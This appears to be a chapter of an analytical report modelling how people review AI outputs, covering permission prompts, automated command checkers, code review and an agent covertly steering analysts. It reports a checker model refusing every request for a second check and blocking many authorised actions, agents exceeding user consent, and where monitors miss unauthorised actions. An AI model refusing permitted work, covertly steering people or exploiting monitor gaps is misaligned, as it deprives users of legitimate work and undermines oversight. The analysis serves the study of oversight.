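In this experiment too, the criterion measures how willing people are to report a theme, not how willing they are to follow advice. The AI could recommend either answer, and Benk and Miller do not calculate separate rates for following its right and wrong recommendations. Someone who becomes more willing to report a theme will accept more wrong recommendations that a theme is present, but will also reject more wrong recommendations that it is absent. The result therefore does not show that people became less critical of the AI.

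The researchers measured decision time but did not control it. People who received a plain recommendation were the fastest group, averaging 28.9 seconds per decision. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds. The kind of help could have changed speed and the criterion separately, or people could have decided faster because they required less evidence. To find out whether speed caused the shift in the criterion, the researchers would have had to give people the same kind of help and vary the time they had.

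A lower boundary by itself is also a poor explanation, because it should have reduced sensitivity in the faster group. The recommendation may have replaced some of the evidence people would otherwise have gathered.

Each person completed ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, became readier to accept a theme between the two stages. The criterion did not change reliably for people who worked alone or explored evidence without a recommendation. Sensitivity improved in every group, most among those who explored the evidence. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort that makes people better at the task.

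Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task had no effect on the criterion, and they conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The participants were members of the public, and a similar average criterion does not prove that recommendations influenced knowledgeable people as much as others. In the pathology experiment, participants with more experience relied less on the AI, although that study measured the weight of advice rather than the criterion.

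### Choosing between an AI and a person

If a recommendation biases people towards the AI's answer before they weigh the evidence, a drift-diffusion model could in principle capture that bias as a shift in the starting point. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, fitted such a model to choices between AI and human sources of guidance. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 imaginary situations, some requiring factual information and others concerning personal relationships. For each situation, the students moved a slider to show whether they preferred guidance from an AI such as ChatGPT or from a person.

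The lower boundary in the model represents choosing the AI, and the upper boundary represents choosing the person. The starting point is on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 halfway between the two boundaries.

| | Factual situations | Social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | −1.26 (towards the AI) | 0.70 (towards the person) |
| Boundary | 2.94 | 3.37 |
| Starting point | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that students preferred the AI for facts because evidence in its favour built up quickly, not because they began with a bias towards it. But in the model, only the drift rate and the boundary could vary between situations. The starting point was the same in all of them, so the model could not show whether students started closer to the AI in factual situations.

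The measurements were also poorly suited to the model. The AI was always on the left, so a preference for the AI cannot be separated from a preference for that side. Response times probably include time spent reading the situation and adjusting the slider, so they are hard to interpret as deliberation time. The drift rates correlated strongly with the slider positions (an average of 0.74 within each student), but the slider positions also determined which choices the model was fitted to, so some correlation was inevitable.

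Even a better version of this experiment would reveal little about reviewing. The students chose whom to ask before either source had answered, so they had no output to check. Neither choice was correct or incorrect, so the drift rate measures how strongly they preferred a source, not how well they could recognise an error. A student who strongly prefers to ask an AI for facts might still check its answers carefully. The researchers did not vary the time available, so these results cannot show whether a deadline would change that.

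## How do people approve AI agents' commands and code in practice?

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code. Many agents ask the user's permission before a risky step, and many finish by submitting code for a person to review. Both kinds of decision leave records, so researchers can study them in ordinary work as well as in experiments. The records contain many approvals but seldom show which approved items were bad, so it is hard to tell whether people approve too much.

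### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user to allow or deny individual commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands without reading them. The rate alone cannot show this, since nearly all of the commands may have been acceptable. The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users do not accept everything Claude Code proposes. But people may reject plans more often because more of them are unsuitable. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one before work begins, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work under way.

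Users' settings are better evidence of approval without reading. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

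These users have approved commands before seeing them. In the drift-diffusion model, this corresponds to starting at the approval boundary. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear under these rules. If people mostly write rules for commands they consider routine, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, which makes such a high approval rate somewhat more worrying.

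### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also measured misses directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

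Only 143 testers blocked the command, a hit rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers blocked. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, which can serve as a rough estimate of this false-alarm rate. That figure gives the testers a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5, so they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones but leaned strongly towards approving. The table applies the same method to the decline during a session.

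| Case | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| After 50 prompts, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| After 50 prompts, if sensitivity stays the same | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If testers still blocked 3% of safe commands after 50 prompts, they had almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they blocked only 0.5%, they could still tell the two apart as well as before but had become much more willing to approve. Their answers to the ordinary prompts in the same sessions would show which of these had happened.

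The stand-in is crude because it comes from different people doing different work, and it includes commands that users rejected because they were dangerous or not what the users wanted. If the testers blocked 1% of safe commands, their overall d′ was about 1.2, and if they blocked 10%, it was about 0.2. The criterion changes less, from 1.7 to 1.2, so the testers' lean towards approving is much more certain than their skill.

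The decline could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been working faster, or paying less attention, from the start.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. People may be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. But these testers were not working on their own code or computers, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. If a tester noticed the danger but approved anyway because the environment was disposable, the approval would still count as a miss.

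Anthropic also had an interest in a low hit rate. It published the study to support its decision to replace manual approval as the default with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. This interest is no reason to dismiss a count as simple as 143 out of 1,053, but the company chose the commands, the testers and the comparison.

Whether a c of 1.5 is too lenient depends on how rare dangerous commands are and how much damage they do. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the formula for the best criterion gives the testers' value when a miss does about 310 times as much harm as a false alarm. If wrongly blocking a command wastes one minute, that means a miss that wastes about five hours of work. Losing a morning's uncommitted code might do less harm than that, and deleting a company's production database would do far more, so the same criterion could be sensible for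 some commands and reckless for others.

### What changes when threats are common?

People block a much larger share of dangerous commands when they expect them. Alex Wauters, a software developer, published a browser game in which players allow or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed about a third of these, so their hit rate was about 66%, nearly five times that of Anthropic's testers.

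The players also blocked many safe commands. In 59% of cases they denied a command that sets up a company's internal source of software packages, and in 45% they denied one that deletes old build files. These two were among the safe commands denied most often, so the overall false-alarm rate was probably lower. If it was 20%, the players' d′ was about 1.3 and their c about 0.2. If it was 40%, d′ was about 0.7 and c about −0.1. On either assumption, they were far less inclined to approve than the testers.

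The base rate alone could produce a difference this large. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1 and considers approving a threat twice as bad as blocking a safe command. If 34% of commands are threats, a reviewer using the best criterion would block 70% of threats and 32% of safe commands. If only 5% are threats, the same reviewer's best criterion would lead them to block 4% of threats and 0.3% of safe commands.

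The warning probably has an effect of its own, apart from the base rate. Players knew that some commands were threats, and their only task was to look for them. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, which the prompts interrupted. A person thinking about a bug may read a command only to check that it fits the task, which would lower sensitivity as well as shift the criterion. The two studies also used different commands and different people, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the base rate.

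The players' miss rate varied with the kind of threat. They missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of commands that read files outside the project, such as stored passwords for cloud services. The command they missed most often, at 65%, was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. The command's name doesn't indicate this, but the script's full text was visible in the log just above the prompt.

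Players missed these three disguised commands 53% of the time, compared with 28% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. This looks like an incomplete search, because the decisive evidence was on the screen but outside the command. A player who read only the command could not have found it, however strict their criterion. In real work the evidence may be further away, because an agent can edit a script and ask to run it much later.

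For some commands, the right decision depends on the user. For example, 46% of players approved a command that displays the user's shell settings file. The command leaks passwords only if the user keeps them in that file. An evaluator who labelled it a threat for everyone would count some correct approvals as misses.

Miss rates fell over the first few commands of a run and then rose towards the end. Wauters considers both fatigue and time pressure as explanations. An average run had only about ten commands, so time pressure seems more likely.

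Many players blocked commands indiscriminately. About 35% caught every threat in their run, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything. Some of the players who blocked indiscriminately or approved everything may not have read any commands.

### Do reviewers of agents' code become less careful?

A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared codebase, whereas a permission prompt concerns one action. A reviewer can approve the pull request, ask for changes or just comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026, *Habituation at the Gate*) studied people who reviewed coding agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Their data cover seven months of 2025 and projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and compared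 each person's earlier and later reviews, using 11,429 reviews in total.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The average number of inline comments (notes on particular lines of code) fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Yet the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours.

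These approval rates are far below the 97% for permission prompts partly because most of the reviews were only comments. Among reviews that either approved or asked for changes, about 71% were approvals in the first tenth of reviews and 88% in the last tenth.

The longer delay includes nights, weekends, other work and time in a queue, so it doesn't mean that people read more carefully. A reviewer who opens a pull request after 13 hours and approves it in ten seconds has the same recorded delay as one who opens it after 12 hours and studies it for an hour. In the drift-diffusion model, nearly all of this delay is non-decision time. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues but spent less time actively inspecting the code. Longer queues are plausible, but the study didn't measure inspection time, so it cannot show that people who read faster approved more.

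Yu and colleagues consider the best explanation to be "reflexive habituation", in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their main evidence is the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect as thoroughly as before. People who became more approving also tended to comment less, with a correlation of −0.56.

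This argument has two weaknesses. First, comments only measure the problems that people choose to mention, and better code gives them less to mention however thoroughly they read it. Second, reviews that approve tend to need fewer comments than reviews that ask for changes. In the extreme case where approvals have no comments and other reviews have as many as before, the rise in approvals from the first to the last tenth would alone cut the average number of comments by 20%, almost all of the observed fall.

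Reading less can also be justified, as in Lijo's model of checking. A reviewer who has found few faults in an agent's first fifty pull requests has good reason to spend less time on the next one.

The other comparisons in the study narrow the possibilities without deciding between habituation and justified trust:

- In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same projects (31% against 38%). By June they approved them more often, by about 10 percentage points. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything.
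- The typical size of agents' pull requests did not shrink, so the later ones were probably not much simpler. Their quality could still have improved, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025.
- Approval rose by similar amounts for three of the agents among people who had reviewed more than one, so an improvement in a single agent is not enough to explain it.
- Approval rose with a reviewer's experience more than with the date. But the two increase together for any one person, and people may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks.

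The study did not measure whether the code was good, so the same approval rates are consistent with opposite conclusions. The table shows hypothetical reviewers with a d′ of 2 who approve 71% of pull requests at first and 88% later. These rates exclude reviews that only comment.

| Case | Bad pull requests | c | Bad ones rejected | Bad ones approved, per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 35% | 0.5 | 69% | 11 |
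| Later, if only the code improves | 8% | 0.5 | 69% | 2 |
| Later, if only the criterion shifts | 35% | 1.5 | 32% | 24 |

The number of bad changes that got through fell sharply if the agents improved, but more than doubled if the reviewers became more lenient. The truth may lie between the two, but no analysis of approvals and comments alone could show where. Testing a sample of the approved code for faults months later would help much more.

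### What developers say about their own reviewing

Developers report that they are stricter with AI-written code than with other people's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving the AI-written ones. When they could not resolve a doubt in the time available, 44% would usually block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one.

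These answers describe a criterion that favors rejection and a higher boundary. They fit the lower approval of agents' code in January 2025, but don't obviously fit its higher approval by June. The people, projects and dates differ, so there is no direct contradiction. Respondents may also have described how they think they should review code, or how they review it when they have time.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complexity makes faults harder to find, so in this case the code itself may matter more than the reviewer's attitude to AI.

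Even people who review code carefully may not apply the same care to permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

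Developers were most likely to approve an action without close review when it involved access to the internet and connected tools (36% often did so) and least likely when it involved reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Those who inspected "diffs", which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve several of the more dangerous types of action without close review. A diff shows changes to code, though, so an action such as copying a password to an outside server may not appear in it.

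Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong, and they also reported less scrutiny of the actions that still needed approval, so it is unlikely that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

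Reviewers are also short of time. About 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. A reviewer who cannot keep up has to lower the decision boundary for some items or skip them.

The survey cannot show how many bad actions people approved, because "often" and "without close review" mean different things to different people, and an action approved at a glance may be harmless. The sample was also not representative. The researchers kept 203 of 583 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

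### Judgement calls with no right answer

Agents also make choices that no reviewer could mark as errors. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had helped a fictional cooperative's farms. They then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible options.

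In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin secretly instructed the agent to argue honestly for one randomly chosen option in each decision. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation, so an agent could influence a conclusion through the choices that lead to it.

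Neither d′ nor a criterion for errors applies here because neither option was bad, so the trial is a fairly clean test of what people do when the evidence does not decide between the options. In the drift-diffusion model, when the drift rate is zero, the choice depends only on chance and the starting point. The probability of reaching the agent's option first is (A + x₀)/2A, so a probability of 86% requires a starting point 72% of the way from the middle to that option's boundary.

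The order of events fits a shifted starting point. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also supplied arguments, which could have biased the drift. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, so its influence wasn't limited to cases where they had no opinion.

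When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager reading their explanations would have found reasons for each choice but little sign that the agent had made most of the choices.

Following the agent may still have been sensible. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell, from 90 minutes to 65. Analysts who saw the agent write sound code had some reason to trust its opinions too, because they did not know that those opinions had been randomly assigned.

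The agent's instructions probably made it more one-sided than usual. But an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents may also steer many analysts in one direction. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and specialists might have had firmer views. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

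Expertise seems to help people avoid errors when they work with agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and closely checked the agent's output, so they finished less. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but a higher boundary in the drift-diffusion model would produce the same trade of speed for accuracy.

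### When approving the machine means refusing a person

Whether approval is lenient depends on what the machine has proposed. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on a system that the health insurer Cigna used to process claims. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When they did not match, company doctors signed off the denials in batches, according to former employees cited by Consumer Action (2023), a consumer organisation.

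Cigna's system let its doctors deny a claim without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 denials took ten seconds (Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

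A doctor who signs 50 denials with one click makes one decision about the whole batch. The doctor learns nothing that would distinguish one claim from another, so their sensitivity for individual claims is zero. The average of 1.2 seconds therefore does not represent 300,000 quick judgements, even though it is close to the decision times in many laboratory tasks.

Whether a reviewer leans towards approving or rejecting depends on what counts as the item under review. If the item is the algorithm's proposed denial, a bad item is a denial of a claim that Cigna should have paid, and a doctor who signs every denial approves everything. If the item is the patient's claim, the same doctor rejects everything. A person who checks AI outputs can therefore be extremely lenient towards the system while being extremely strict towards the people it affects.

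Cigna disputes the criticism, saying it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper. Two members of its health plans later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, as state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

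The company's account could be partly right. If the algorithm only checks whether one code matches another, a doctor may have little to add, and most of the denials may follow the terms of the policy. But a signature that takes about a second is not evidence that a doctor considered the patient's medical needs, as insurance rules in many states expect. The published figures do not show how many denials were wrong, so they give no hit rate for the doctors or error rate for the algorithm.

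Appeals would reveal some of the errors, but few people appeal. American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited by PBS. If 10% of Cigna's 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed those at the same rate, they would have appealed only about 60 of the 30,000 wrong denials and paid the bills for the rest. Patients with a strong case may appeal more often, but a doctor who signed thousands of denials could still go months without learning of a mistake.

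## Which remedies change sensitivity, caution or criterion?

A team whose reviewers miss too many faults can give them more time, show them better evidence or make them more willing to reject. Each can raise the hit rate, but the side effects differ. The table starts from the hasty reviewer in the earlier examples, who has a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 1. Each change is just large enough to raise the hit rate to 88%. Throughout, 5% of outputs are bad.

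| Change | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Mean decision time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% | 0.92 |
| Boundary doubled | 88% | 12% | 3.05 |
| Drift rate doubled | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Starting point moved 0.43 towards "reject" | 88% | 50% | 0.86 |

A higher boundary slows the reviewer's decisions. In a queue of 1,000, shifting the starting point towards rejection makes the reviewer catch about seven more bad outputs but wrongly reject about 220 more good ones. A higher drift rate makes the reviewer faster and more accurate, but it requires better evidence, which someone has to produce.

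### More time and better evidence

Slower reading went with fewer misses in the CT-scan experiment and in the code-review data. But extra time helps only if people use it to search, and it is hard to make them do so. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes studies in which people did not search more thoroughly even when an eye tracker showed them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

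Better evidence could be a test that fails when the code is wrong, or a plain summary of which files a command will delete and where it will send data. With such a summary in the prompt, players of Wauters's game would not have had to search the log for the script behind a harmless-looking command. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who explored evidence without a recommendation improved most with practice, but there is still little direct evidence that summaries help people review agents' actions.

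Results from automated reviewers suggest that better evidence may not reduce misses. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested language models that decide whether an agent's action goes beyond what the user asked for. The models did better when the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. More information about the action's target helped less. With it, the models wrongly blocked fewer authorised actions (16% instead of 25%) but still missed about 59% of the unauthorised ones. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 while c rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The models became better at telling authorised from unauthorised actions but also readier to approve, so only false alarms fell.

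### The price of a stricter criterion

The same study contains an accidental example of a criterion shift. When Claude Code's checker used a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused all 197 requests for a detailed second check. Claude Code blocks an action if its checker gives no verdict, so misses fell from 10 of 24 unauthorised actions to 1, but wrongful blocks rose from 23 of 224 authorised actions to 134. By these figures, d′ stayed at about 1.5, while c fell from 0.5 to −1.0. Counting only misses would have made the new model's judgement look much better.

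An employer can shift a reviewer's criterion by penalizing misses more heavily. In the earlier example with a base rate of 5%, a d′ of 1.5 and misses five times as harmful as false alarms, doubling the penalty for misses lowers the best criterion from 0.89 to 0.43. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer then catches 31 bad ones instead of 22 and wrongly rejects 113 good ones instead of 48. The nine extra catches justify the 65 extra false alarms if a miss is really ten times as harmful as a false alarm, but not if it is only five times as harmful.

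Rewards seem to have the expected effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewarding people for finding targets made them less likely to miss rare ones.

### Planted faults at airports

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was not, colleagues inspect the bag.

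Planted threats make threats seem more common, which should make officers more willing to reject. According to the formula for the best criterion, an officer with a d′ of 3 who expects a threat in 2.9% of bags should set c about 3.4 lower than one who expects a threat in one bag in a million.

Planted threats can also be used to measure the hit rate. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to plant threats in 2.9% of bags. About 100 planted threats per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers if the average hit rate was below 90%. Decisions with consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining, require more reliable scores, which took an average of 214 planted threats per officer.

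Officers who scored higher on planted threats were also more likely to pass covert tests with real objects, in which people tried to carry weapons and other prohibited items through security. The officers found 79% of these items. However, their average hit rate was higher for planted threats, so that rate overstated how many real ones they would find.

Buser and colleagues could not tell from the airport's data whether good scores reflected sensitivity or a readiness to reject, because they had no false-alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of other bags that officers stopped, many of them for reasons such as oversized liquids.

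Planted faults can also be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 images with planted threats. The officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to spot fakes may score well without getting better at finding real weapons. A code reviewer could also learn to recognise the style of planted bugs.

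### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues tested a more concentrated version of this remedy in 2007, as Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of these contained a target. At intervals, they also searched ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, and half of these contained a target. The bursts lowered the miss rate for rare targets to the level for common ones. False alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly moved the criterion.

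Bursts may sometimes improve sensitivity too, since d′ also rose in later studies of people who screen cell samples for cancer and of newly trained airport officers. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the airport officers' improvement carried over to the next set of bags, in which threats were rare again. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items, so a team would have to keep repeating the bursts. The ten bursts in the 2007 experiment added 40% to the work.

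Chen and Howe tried to avoid this extra work. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each scan. The researchers simulated a system in which only one person reads each scan and the time saved is spent on planted targets. Students searched for a letter or a blurred disc that appeared in 4% of the real images. With planted targets added, 44% of all images contained a target.

In the first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. They apparently became both more cautious and more willing to report a target. Hits and false alarms both rose in the second experiment, and probably in the first, but neither experiment produced convincing evidence of higher sensitivity. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could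 have missed a moderate improvement.

The four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* gave more encouraging results. When the researchers scattered planted targets among real images, people found more of the real targets and the false-alarm rate did not measurably change. The researchers interpret this as higher sensitivity, but false alarms were so rare that a criterion shift is hard to rule out. In the fourth experiment, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. A criterion shift large enough to explain that whole increase would have raised a false-alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.5%.

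Planted targets improved detection only of targets of the same kind. In one version of the second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O, but only one of the letters was planted. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter. A team that plants only destructive commands may therefore get reviewers who are no better at noticing data leaks.

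*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report them, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. This shift in criterion was larger when people received feedback after every answer. When few items are bad, such feedback mostly confirms that approving was right, which reinforces the tendency to approve, whereas feedback on planted faults does not have this drawback.

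Planting faults can also do harm if reviewers were already using a sensible criterion. Suppose that 5% of real outputs are bad, a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, and d′ is 1.5. Adding about 190 planted faults to 1,000 outputs raises the base rate of faults to 20%. A reviewer who adjusts fully to this rate catches 41 of the 50 real faults instead of 22, but wrongly rejects 260 good outputs instead of 48. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total rises from 187 units to 306, which is more than the 250 units from approving everything unread.

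### Filtering by automated checks

An automated check can approve routine items and leave only the rest for people to review. Reviewers then see a higher base rate of items that should be rejected and have more time for each item.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a reviewer has 15 seconds per command, which gives a d′ of 0.5. With the best criterion, the reviewer would approve almost everything. If a filter instead holds back 93.4% of dangerous commands and 8.5% of safe ones for review, the reviewer sees about 93 commands, 10% of them dangerous, and can spend 2.7 minutes on each in the same total time. The extra time raises d′ to 1.6. With the best criterion for this shorter queue, the reviewer catches about eight of the ten dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 31 safe ones. These figures are optimistic, because the safe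 commands that a filter holds back are likely to be the ones that look dangerous.

The filter's rates in this example come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a two-stage automated check. The first stage makes a fast yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags, which is the person's job in the example. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed. It prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

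| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers (August) | 1,053 planted commands | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Automated check (August) | The same planted commands | 89% | Not reported |
| First stage alone (March) | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Both stages (March) | The same 52 actions | 83% | 0.4% |
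| Both stages (March) | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% | 0.4% |

The second stage loses some hits but avoids most of the false alarms. It also improves sensitivity, raising d′ on the real actions from about 2.9 to 3.6. But there are only 52 of these actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The automated check caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the hit rate only from the check's 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. A second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers find the same commands hard to recognise.

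The check did worse in the independent test of authorisation. Before the switch to Opus 5.5, Claude Code's checker blocked 14 of the 24 unauthorised actions (58%) and 10% of the authorised ones. That test used different actions, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's figures, but they suggest that the 89% hit rate does not apply to unauthorised actions in general. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

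In the March design, file reads and edits to project files skip the check, so a later review has to catch any harmful change to the code itself. The check also ignores the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, so that neither can distort its decisions. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check therefore cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

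In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

Nobody reviews the actions that a filter approves, so its misses are hard to find. In the example with 1,000 commands, about one in 1,400 of the approved commands is dangerous. Random spot checks would rarely catch one, so planted faults are a more practical way to measure the filter's hit rate.

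### Advice or independent judgements?

A team can also change how it combines the judgements of people and AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, modelled a person who makes a yes-or-no judgement, sees the AI's answer and can then switch. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and q the AI's. H is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and F is the share of right advice that they reject, both counted only when the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated and the person never switches after agreeing with the AI,

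joint accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)H + (1 − p)q(1 − F)

The first term covers cases in which the person and the advice are both right. The second covers cases in which the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases in which the person is wrong and accepts correct advice.

A lean towards accepting helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the AI is then right in most of their disagreements. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the AI is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A person with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion reaches a joint accuracy of 86.5%, below the AI's 90% alone. The best criterion for this person, a strong lean towards accepting (c = 1.35), raises joint accuracy to 90.5%.

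Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without AI help. When the second person is as accurate as the first, this gives

joint accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

This is the advice formula with H equal to p and F equal to 1 − p. Advice taken with a neutral criterion therefore does better only if people can recognise wrong advice more reliably than they can solve the problem themselves. The table assumes a d′ of 1 for people who receive advice.

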